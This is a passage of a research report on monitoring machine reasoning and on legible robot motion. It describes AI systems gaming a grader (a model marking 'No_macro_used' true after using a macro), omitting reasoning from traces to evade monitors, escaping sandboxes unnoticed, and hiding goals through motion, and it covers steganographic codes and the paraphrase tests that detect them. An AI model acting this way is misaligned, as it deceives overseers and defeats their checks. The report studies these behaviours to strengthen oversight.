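An omission can also be innocent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that result. Tracing how internal features influence the output, a second method, also revealed the early calculation. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think that the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to hide it. A reader of the transcript would still have been wrong about where the answer came from.

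### Two networks that share English but not a code

Cunningham returned to private codes in a follow-up post in 2022. The new proposal trains two note-writing networks separately, from different starting points and on slightly different data, and gives both of them human-written examples. Let H be the part of a note that uses words as people do, and S the part that carries a private code. For the same observation o, the proposal expects that

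H₁(o) = H₂(o), but S₁(o) ≠ S₂(o)

The networks learn H from the same source, human language, but there is no reason for them to learn the same S. A procedure that keeps only what they share should keep the English and remove the codes.

The obvious procedure is to connect the two networks and train them together. This would help at first, because neither could read the other's code and only the English would be of use. With more training, however, they would agree on a new code. Cunningham therefore suggests freezing a copy of each network from time to time. Each network then learns to write text that both frozen copies, the other network's and its own, would have been likely to write. For a message m from the first network, the loss is approximately

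L(m) = −( ln p̂₁(m) + ln p₂(m) )

Here p̂₁ is the probability that the first network's own frozen copy gives to the message, and p₂ is the probability that the second network gives to it. Suppose "the glass is full" has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Its loss is 0.69 + 0.92, or about 1.6. A coded phrase might have a p̂₁ of 0.5 but a p₂ of only 0.001, which gives a loss of 7.6. Since the notes are also penalized for length, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to delete the coded phrase. Without the p̂₁ term, the first network could lower its loss by picking up the second network's code.

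Cunningham feared that the codes would come back, because the loss removes coded phrases from the notes but leaves most of the internal mechanisms that produced them. Once training returned to rewarding performance, the network might relearn its code very quickly, so the hidden information would fall during each cleaning phase and rise again soon after. Running both kinds of training at the same time, with the frozen copies regularly updated, might prevent this, but someone would have to find the right balance between the two.

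Cunningham allowed that some ways of hiding information may be "natural", in which case both networks could find them independently. The bird-photograph networks that shared a pretrained starting point did much the same. The loss also penalises unusual truths. If one network has detected the raised edge of the carpet and the other has not, a sentence about the edge has a low probability under the second network, just as a code would. The sentence the owner most needs could therefore be one of the first that training removes.

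The post reported no experiment. It suggested starting with two small networks that compress photographs of faces into a few values, each tied to a named property such as skin tone or the angle of the head. Researchers would change one value and check that only the matching property changed. A later test would check whether a game-playing agent's notes, which were supposed to record discrete facts, also contained continuous quantities.

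### Rewriting the text to look for a code

With a finished system, an auditor can test for codes by changing the wording, keeping the meaning and measuring how much is lost. Natural language autoencoders suit this test because they rebuild an activation from its explanation, so the loss is simply the fall in FVE, the fraction of the activation's variance that the rebuilt version explains:

loss = FVE(original explanation) − FVE(rewritten explanation)

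Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points in their explanations, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It should have grown if training had been encoding information in the order of the points or the choice of English words. The result is also mild evidence that single words haven't drifted from their ordinary meanings. If the reconstructor had learned a private meaning for "craft", for example, a French translation of the ordinary meaning should have lowered the FVE more.

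Two other rewrites, one that removed contradictory claims and one that cut the explanation to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE a good deal. These losses may have increased late in training. Because both rewrites delete information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the losses as clear evidence of a code. That is fair, but it means a large loss is hard to interpret.

A small drop in FVE after rewording doesn't rule out a hidden message. FVE averages over everything in the activation, so a single hidden yes or no might contribute almost nothing to it, and rewording could destroy that message while hardly changing the score. The test can show that the wording carries little of the information, but it could miss the one bit an operator cares about.

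The explanations also became steadily worse written during training, as one might expect when no reward depends on good writing, even as they became more informative on tests with known answers. Measuring how well the activation can be rebuilt would not reveal that the text was getting harder to read.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the same model, so they may already associate the same phrasing with the same internal state, without having to develop a code together during training. If so, the fact that the loss from paraphrasing did not grow during training is weaker evidence against a hidden code. The small size of the loss is still evidence against one, unless the paraphrasing model has the same associations and preserves them.

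One response would be to have several unrelated models rewrite the verbalizer's explanations during training before they reach the reconstructor, much as Cunningham's Synonymizer rewrites notes. But the paraphrase test would then lose most of its value as a check, because training would have selected explanations that pass it, and auditors would need a different test. Paraphrasing is also an incomplete defence, as Zhou and May found in *Conceptual Steganography* (2026).

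Evidence about hidden codes in robots' text is missing. Manalu and colleagues paraphrased the traces of driving models, but to set a baseline for changes of meaning, not to search for codes. ORION responded similarly to original and shuffled text, but this isn't evidence of a code either, because shuffling would destroy most codes. Many robot policies learn to write by imitating traces from a vision-language model, which helps keep the usual meanings of their words. The pressure on those meanings to shift should be greater when reinforcement learning rewards the movement that follows the text, so a paraphrase test would be most useful there.

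### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The recent findings on omission come from studies of language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

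One of these properties is the need to write out working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated between 8 minutes and an hour for tasks that Astra completes half the time. It gives AISI's estimate for mathematics as 30 minutes, so all these numbers are rough. The same team had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks with many dependent steps, such as puzzles and chains of lookups.

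OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) looks for the causes by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. The first ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general, so the loss of written reasoning is a side effect of ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish such evidence for their own models.

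A model's architecture can also let it do more computation between one word and the next. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its latent state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they become more capable.

The second measure, control over the text, has also changed quickly. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, from March 2026, tested whether models could follow rules while they reasoned, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. At the time, OpenAI thought this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring. By December, AISI had found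 that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, but could rarely do so over tens of thousands of words. The March paper found that more reinforcement learning was associated with less control over the text, while OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it.

AISI explicitly instructed the models to leave information out, so its tests don't show how often this happens in normal use. Some evidence suggests that it can happen with much less prompting. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, when Astra had information that a monitor was reading its reasoning, or instructions to evade one, it could produce shorter traces that often "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs".

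If the text contains nothing useful, an operator can judge the machine only by its actions. AISI tested a monitor that could see only actions by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

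Readouts can recover some of what a trace omits. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. It gave no reason for the line in its text. Explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever would grade the work. Such explanations often contain false details, so this is a lead for an investigator rather than proof of what the model was doing.

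### When a task can't be done without text

The case for continuing to read reasoning traces is that models sometimes need them to complete a task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish text that justifies a decision after the fact from text that does part of the computation. A model can omit or falsify a justification without hurting its performance, but if it omits reasoning it needs to work out what to do, it will fail at the task.

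The reason lies in how these networks calculate. In a simplified picture, a model with N layers can carry out about N dependent steps for each token. Let s be the number of dependent steps that a task requires:

- if s ≤ N, the model can finish without writing anything
- if s > N, it needs about s/N passes, and the intermediate results have to go into the text

A model with 60 layers takes about ten passes to do a task of 600 steps, and a monitor can read the text it produces between passes. A looped model that runs through its layers ten times per token could do the same task without producing any text.

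Emmons and colleagues tested the argument by repeating earlier experiments in which models had behaved badly without admitting it. They made the bad behaviour harder, so that the models had to reason their way to it, and this reasoning revealed what they were doing. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. Emmons and colleagues expect that many of the most severe harms would also require planning that models have to reason through.

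Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but called it fragile, and advised developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, also at AISI, discussed how monitoring that depends on necessity could degrade. The later results on GPT-6 Astra show that this degradation has started. The principle still holds, but only for harder tasks than a year ago.

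Making the text necessary discourages omissions, but it doesn't ensure that the text will be in plain English. A network that depends on its text gains more from packing extra information into it and using words in nonstandard ways than one that can ignore the text. Cunningham's proposal needs so many safeguards against codes because its note step forces the network to depend on the text. A text-conditioned robot with a wide bypass has much less to gain from a code, but it can also leave the carpet out of its text without driving any worse.

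### Whether robots meet the condition

Most physical tasks in current experiments don't require the robot to write down intermediate results. TacitVLA did about as well without reading its own reasoning, and Dreamer plans entirely in latent states. The robot can also observe intermediate results in its surroundings. Once it has picked up a glass, the next camera image shows the glass in the gripper, so it can continue without a written record.

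The exceptions are tasks in which the robot has to remember something or work something out. In the button-pressing task, the count existed only in the written ledger, so an operator would have good reason to trust that the robot was using the count shown there. The ARC tasks may be another exception because their instructions are vague and leave out steps.

The wine robot's choice between two routes is unlikely to qualify, because it involves a few facts and one comparison, far less than the mathematics GPT-6 Astra can do unaided. The harm also differs in kind from those Emmons and colleagues have in mind. A robot doesn't need a plan to spill wine or hand a knife to a toddler, and many such accidents involve no deciding thought to write down.

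Nobody has published figures for robots comparable to AISI's 40 minutes, or measured how often robots' traces omit the real reason for a movement. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the scene where removing a truck reversed the direction in Alpamayo's trace but not its path. Something absent from the trace must have kept the path from reversing too. Repeating Lu and colleagues' comparison on more tasks would be a practical way to find out which tasks need text.

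Long household jobs are the most likely to need extended reasoning, because the robot must keep track of many dependent steps. For example, it might have to clear a kitchen before guests arrive without using the dishwasher or waking the baby. The planner may well be a general-purpose model like the one in *HomeBody*, and such models now do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down.

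## Legible planning: behaviour that shows its goal

In legible planning, a robot chooses its movements partly so that someone watching can tell early what it is trying to do. A robot can leave its reasoning out of a text, but it has to move to fetch a glass of wine, and its owner can watch it. The owner needs no text or list of concepts, but the robot needs a planner that can compare paths and a model of what an observer would conclude from each.

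### Legible, predictable and explicable

People watching a robot can infer its goal from its movement or, if they already know the goal, anticipate the movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses these two inferences to define legible and predictable motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. A hand that reaches straight for a cup is predictable, but if a second cup stands close to the first, an observer can't tell until late which one it is reaching for. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable motion to the scrawl someone would expect in a friend's diary, and legible motion to the careful letters the friend uses for other readers.

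The term "explicable" comes from research on task planning, where a robot chooses a sequence of steps and not just the shape of one movement. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan explicable when it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, which is nearly what Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa mean by predictable. They reserve "predictable" for a plan whose opening leaves few ways to finish it. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines all three using the observer's model of the robot:

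```
Legible       high P(true goal | behaviour so far)
Predictable   high P(rest of the behaviour | behaviour so far)
Explicable    small distance between the plan and the nearest plan the observer expects
```

If two equally short paths lead round the dining table, both are explicable, but the owner can't predict which the robot will take. If the robot leaves by the front door and heads round the outside of the house, she may be able to predict the rest of its route, even though she would never have expected it to go that way. The experiments below use "predictable" in Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's sense.

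### What an observer can tell from half a path

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that an observer expects efficient movement. She judges each possible goal by how much of a detour the path so far would be for a robot heading there. If the cost of a movement is simply its length, then

extra distance for G = length so far + shortest distance from here to G − shortest distance from the start to G

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp( −extra distance for G )

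Here P(G) is the probability she gave to goal G before the robot moved.

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a cup at (1, 4), while another cup stands at (−1, 4). The observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2). It has travelled 2.06 units and is 2.06 from the right cup and 2.50 from the left one. Both cups were 4.12 from the start, so going through this point adds 0 to the direct distance to the right cup and 0.44 to the left. The probability that the right cup is the target is 1 / (1 + e^−0.44), or about 61%. The table compares this with a path that curves out through (1.5, 2).

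| Path | Extra distance, right cup | Extra distance, left cup | Probability of right cup | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (0.5, 2) | 0 | 0.44 | 61% | 4.12 |
| Bowed, through (1.5, 2) | 0.44 | 1.58 | 76% | 4.56 |

The bowed path is about 11% longer than the straight path. It is inefficient for either cup, but much more so for the left one.

Dragan and Srinivasa plan a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over the path, giving more weight to the early part. A program then adjusts the path step by step to raise this average. The resulting paths curved away from the wrong object, much as an animator would have drawn them, although nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate.

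The formula doesn't limit how strange a path can be. A path through (5, 2) would be 2.4 times as long as the straight one, and the model would give the right cup a probability of 86%. A real observer would probably wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum cost, β, to keep the path within what they call a trust region, where people still reason roughly as the model assumes.

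### How people read the movements

In the 2013 experiments, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching towards one of two objects placed close together. The reach followed either a predictable or a legible path. Before watching, some participants drew the path they expected, and afterwards they rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

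Legible paths scored 6.75 on a measure that combined speed with correctness, compared with 5.73 for predictable ones and 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. Predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do. Each described a different movement, and none described the straight reach that the observer model was based on. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above.

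Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested the trust region with seven paths for the dot, from a straight line to a very wide curve. They recruited 320 people and got 297 usable answers. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the widest curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw the β = 40 path, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

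*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested legible motion in person rather than on video. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. Teamwork was most fluent with legible motion and least fluent with functional motion. However, the experimenters had picked the least legible of a small set of functional paths, so that comparison exaggerates the problem with ordinary planners.

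The participants also rated the legible motion as more expected, although in theory it should be less expected. This effect disappeared in a follow-up where people didn't have to infer the goal. People who find a robot easy to work with seem to decide afterwards that it moved as they expected, so their ratings are probably a poor guide to what they could have predicted.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. It notes that researchers have hardly studied how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot, which is what an operator most needs to know.

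### Choosing what to show

Both of the wine robot's routes end in the living room, so a movement that makes the destination obvious doesn't show the owner whether her carpet is at risk. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied a similar problem. Their 45 participants walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. People in a hallway can already see where an oncoming robot is going, but they need to know which side it will pass on.

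The researchers compared five controllers. For each, they measured how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart if neither changed speed or direction. A longer time means that the two settled earlier on how to pass each other.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Time before closest approach | Competence rating, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
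| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| A passing side picked at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. Signalling a passing side helped even when the robot had picked the side at random, so the benefit did not come only from following local custom. But the robots that signalled a side also did more to avoid the person, and some of the benefit may have come from that instead. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell the robot's destination, the answers did not differ significantly between controllers.

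A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive controllers still settled encounters earlier than the one that signalled nothing, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds compared with 0.81. Participants no longer rated the controllers differently, so people may respond to a legible movement without noticing that it was clear.

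Goyal and colleagues' model represents inattention by dividing the cost of each goal by a number λ. In the two-cup example, a λ of 2 lowers the probability of the right cup from 61% to 55% on the straight path and from 76% to 64% on the bowed one. For a very distracted observer, the probability stays near 50% whichever path the hand takes.

The wine robot should therefore treat the two doorways out of the kitchen as its possible goals. If the doorways were laid out like the cups, with distances in metres, rolling an extra 44 centimetres would raise the owner's estimate that the robot was heading for the correct doorway from 61% to 76% by the halfway point. She would still have about a one in four doubt at that point, with about six seconds left before the robot reached the doorway at the hallway robot's speed of 0.33 metres per second.

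### Planning with the owner's expectations

Legible motion reveals a choice that the robot has already made. A planner can also consider the owner's expectations when making the choice. To do so, it needs its own model of the task and an estimate of the owner's. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that a planner can use the human's model to produce explicable plans.

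Suppose the wine robot chooses its route by time alone, and the carpet route takes 20 seconds while the hallway takes 28. The owner expects it to consider spills as well. She thinks there is a one in five chance of a spill on the carpet and would accept a delay of 100 seconds to avoid one, so she counts the carpet route as 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 seconds. She therefore expects the robot to take the hallway, but it takes the carpet route.

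Planning with the owner's model protects the carpet in this case, but it doesn't give the robot a goal of avoiding stains. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that when an observer can't see everything, an agent can stay explicable by keeping its unexpected actions out of view. A robot that plans only to meet its owner's expectations could take the hallway while she is watching and cross the carpet while she is in the garden. They also observe that expectations are hard to separate from preferences. The two can still differ, since the owner may expect a cheap robot to cross the carpet without wanting it to.

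### Explaining only the difference

Sometimes the expected plan is impossible, or much worse than the owner realises. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that the robot should then explain where its model differs from hers. They criticise earlier explanations as a "soliloquy", because the system justified its plan entirely in terms of its own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation E as an update to the human's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one there too:

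best plan in (her model + E) = best plan in the robot's model

The planner looks for the smallest E that works. Suppose the robot is going to cross the carpet, and its model contains four facts that hers lacks: the glass has a lid, a box is blocking the hallway, the battery is at 60%, and someone has moved a lamp. The battery and the lamp don't affect the choice of route, so the robot leaves them out. Telling her about the lid is enough, because it removes the risk of a spill and lowers the carpet route's cost in her model from 40 to 20, below the hallway's 28. Telling her only about the box would also be enough if getting past it raised the hallway's cost to 60.

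Each of these facts is a complete explanation on its own, and no explanation could be smaller, but the owner would surely rather hear about the lid, because if the robot mentions only the box, she will think her carpet is still at risk. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value theoretically equivalent updates differently, so a planner needs more than a count of facts to choose between them.

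The owner could also ask, "Why not the hallway?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* treats such a question as an extra constraint on the plan. The robot would make a new plan that has to use the hallway, and she could compare it with the original.

Model reconciliation is most useful for oversight when the robot's model is wrong, rather than the human's. Preferences can count as part of a model, so the difference to explain may be that the robot gives no weight to stains on the carpet. Once the owner knows this, she can see why the carpet route is best under the robot's model and that she needs to correct that model. She doesn't have to approve of the plan, because the definition requires only that it make sense in her updated model.

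An explanation can also meet that condition and be false. A false report of a box in the hallway would make the carpet route look best just as well as a true one would. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues mention research on agents that lie in this way.

Reconciliation also requires a list of facts to compare, which is a larger obstacle for the robots in this report. Classical planners have such a list, but Dreamer's world model is an array of numbers. Something would have to translate that array into facts before the robot could tell its owner which one she was missing, and the translation could omit details or add false ones, as other readouts can. Barker and Leonetti distinguish translating what an agent plans from explaining why, and they hope that translation will lead to explanation.

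### Where legible motion fails

An observer model that is wrong about a single reach, as it was for HERB, is likely to be even less accurate for a household task. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues note that it is reasonable to guess that people expect a movement to follow a short path, but that their expectations about whole tasks differ widely. A model learned from many people's feedback may not fit the person who owns the robot.

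People in different places may also need to see different movements. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that projects the path and the possible goals onto a plane aligned with the observer's point of view, then calculates legibility there. In the two-cup example, someone sitting far to the right sees one cup behind the other, and the curved path that helps a person at the end of the table comes almost straight towards her. If both people are watching, the robot has to compromise or choose between them.

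The surroundings may leave no room for a detour. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle, the legible path went closer to it than people would expect, because that made the goal clearer. Giving up clearance for clarity is hard to justify when the robot is carrying a full glass. If a third cup stood between the other two, the clearest path to it would be straight, since a curve to either side would suggest the wrong cup.

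Even a perfectly legible path shows a robot's goal but not its beliefs. If the wine robot heads for the carpet, its owner still can't tell whether it has detected the carpet or whether it predicts a spill.

Motion can show one kind of belief, a belief about someone else's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that people steer with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. In a simulation with 20 participants and two possible targets, halfway through a trial, people correctly identified the robot's guess 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, close to chance, and 96% and 99% of the time with two strengths of legible assistance. On a real arm, 15 participants used 27% less control effort with legible assistance because they could let go of the joystick once they saw that the robot had guessed correctly,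 but the task took 12% longer.

The strongest setting was not clearly the best. Some participants in the simulation found it too assertive, and its average collaboration rating was 6.95 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for the milder setting. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion would make the mistake easier to see, but the person might find it harder to correct because the system gives the robot more control as its confidence grows.

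### Hiding a goal with the same formula

A planner that can raise an observer's estimate of the true goal can also lower it. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended the legibility calculation to deception, and Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues describe hiding a goal as the inverse of the legibility problem. The two-cup example needs only a different halfway point:

| Halfway point on the way to the right cup | Probability of right cup | Extra length |
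|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), to reveal the goal | 76% | 11% |
| (0, 2), to hide it | 50% | 3% |
| (−0.5, 2), to suggest the left cup | 39% | 11% |

A robot needs a much shorter detour to hide its goal than to reveal it, because the straight path is already ambiguous. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a generator that produces motion anywhere from ambiguous to distinct, as the designer chooses, so the same system could hide its goal or reveal it.

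An observer who knows the planning program might rerun it with each possible goal to see which one produces the movement she is watching. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan secure if it defeats this check by looking the same whichever goal is real. A robot can also mislead people without being designed to. In the tea experiment, some participants thought the functional motion was an attempt to deceive them, though the planner was only avoiding collisions.

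### What a sentence and a movement each convey

A movement carries very little information. The observer of the two cups starts with one bit of uncertainty. By the halfway point, the straight path has removed about 0.03 bits of it and the bowed path about 0.20. A couple of short sentences can carry over a hundred bits and describe things no path could show, such as the raised edge of the carpet, the chance of a spill or a plan for after the wine arrives. The owner can also read a sentence before the robot sets off.

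Unlike a written plan, a movement can't be bypassed, because it is the action itself. The wine robot can write "by the hallway" and still cross the carpet, but it can't roll towards the hallway without getting closer to it. This applies only to the movement so far, since the robot can still turn round.

An owner who can read the robot's text and watch it move can use the movement to check part of the text, much as SEAL checks predicted actions against a written plan. If the robot writes "by the hallway" and then curves towards the carpet, she knows that something is wrong before it reaches the doorway. The same path gives her no way to check a prediction that "the glass will arrive full".

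## Can operators act on what they read?

Readable text doesn't save the carpet by itself. Before the glass tips, the wine robot's owner has to

1. notice that there is something to read
2. read it
3. judge whether it is true
4. decide what the robot should do instead
5. intervene through a control that works.

If she fails at any one of these, it doesn't matter how faithful the text was.

### How long the steps take

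People read ordinary prose at about four words a second, so a forty-word trace takes ten seconds to read. A car at 50 km/h covers about 139 metres in that time. The table adds rough guesses for the other steps in the wine robot's case.

| Step | Forty-word trace, spoken correction | Eight-word warning, stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 s | 1 s |
| Read | 10 s | 2 s |
| Judge | 5 s | 2 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 1 s |
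| Intervene | 4 s | 1 s |
| Robot responds | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 25 s | 8 s |

In the earlier example, the carpet route took 20 seconds, so the robot would reach the living room before a spoken correction took effect. With the warning and the button, she has time to spare, partly because an unnecessary stop only delays the wine, so she can press the button without being sure that the warning is true.

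A car would travel about 347 metres during the longer sequence and 111 metres during the shorter one. Collisions often develop within two or three seconds, so an operator won't be able to prevent one by reading the car's text, however clear it is.

Readable states have the best chance of being useful in tasks where the machine can wait for someone to read them. The robot can show its owner the route while it is still in the kitchen, and a stopped car can send a question to someone in an office. Some industrial processes, such as heating a large tank, change so slowly that an operator could read a full page and still have most of an hour left. Even when there is time, an owner who has to approve the plan for every glass of wine will probably soon stop reading the plans.

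### People correcting a model's concepts

Even with enough time, people may still judge or correct poorly. Early research on concept bottleneck models measured corrections by having a program replace wrong values with true ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people make the corrections in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin images as either malignant melanoma or a harmless growth. A model suggested a diagnosis and listed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for correcting its value. Half of the participants also had maps that highlighted the relevant parts of the image. The model was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only 70% of those in the study.

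Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes on 32 of the 120 images the group diagnosed. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The study had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped any of them.

The sliders mostly failed at the last step, when doctors intervened. The doctors' changes generally left the concept values as accurate as before or more so, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs the concepts differently than people do. Leakage could produce the same pattern, since a corrected value loses any extra information the predicted value carried.

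They also report that doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 81.8% of the time on images where nobody moved a slider and 65.6% of the time where somebody did. The second figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, and they take this as a sign that sliders help people trust the model the right amount. A simpler explanation is that doctors moved the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis.

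The larger study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play fifteen games of blackjack each. They played the first game without help. In the others, a model suggested whether to take a card, stop or surrender, and some groups also saw concepts such as the total of the player's hand. One model was 98.9% accurate, and the other was 81.3% accurate because it was trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. The table shows how often participants chose the best move. Without a model, they chose it 74.4% of the time.

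| What participants had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| The same with sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same with sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and highlighted images, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and highlighted images, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Adding the concepts to the suggestion raised scores by a barely statistically significant amount. Using the sliders made no significant difference overall. In the table, people who used the sliders did better with the model that made more mistakes, which is plausible because there was more to fix. But only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, and those who did may have differed from the others in skill or interest.

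People were good at finding the errors. As the games went on, they made fewer changes to concepts the model had right, but kept making about two changes per move where it had concepts wrong. The wine robot's owner might likewise learn which of its facts to check.

The slider results also show that a correction can increase trust without improving the result. Participants followed the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had used a slider, compared with 77.1% of the others. This comparison slightly favors the slider moves, because someone who moves a slider may receive several suggestions and can agree with any of them. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was almost the same in both cases, so the extra agreement came from people who accepted a suggestion made after they had changed the model's inputs. With the accurate model, those changes tended to make the suggestions worse. Someone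 could therefore change a correct input, receive a worse suggestion and follow it with more confidence because they had helped to produce it.

Earlier research that Furby and colleagues review is similarly mixed. In one study, people who edited the concepts behind a document recommender improved its accuracy by 20% to 47%. In another, people labelling images often agreed with a model whether it was right or wrong. Letting them direct the model's attention to parts of the image hardly changed their accuracy (72.7%, compared with 73.6% when they couldn't). A third study found that people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts at a time, which limits how many a designer can add to fix an incomplete list.

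### Remote help for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles already employ people to respond to requests for help from the vehicles. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how this works. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but can't drive it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's staff suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes, but the vehicle can still reject or delay their choice.

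Waymo runs the largest of these services that has published staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to the next free agent, who returns to the pool after answering. Waymo's letter to the senator, published with Interiano's, gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The letter also states that these requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions, which the car handles alone.

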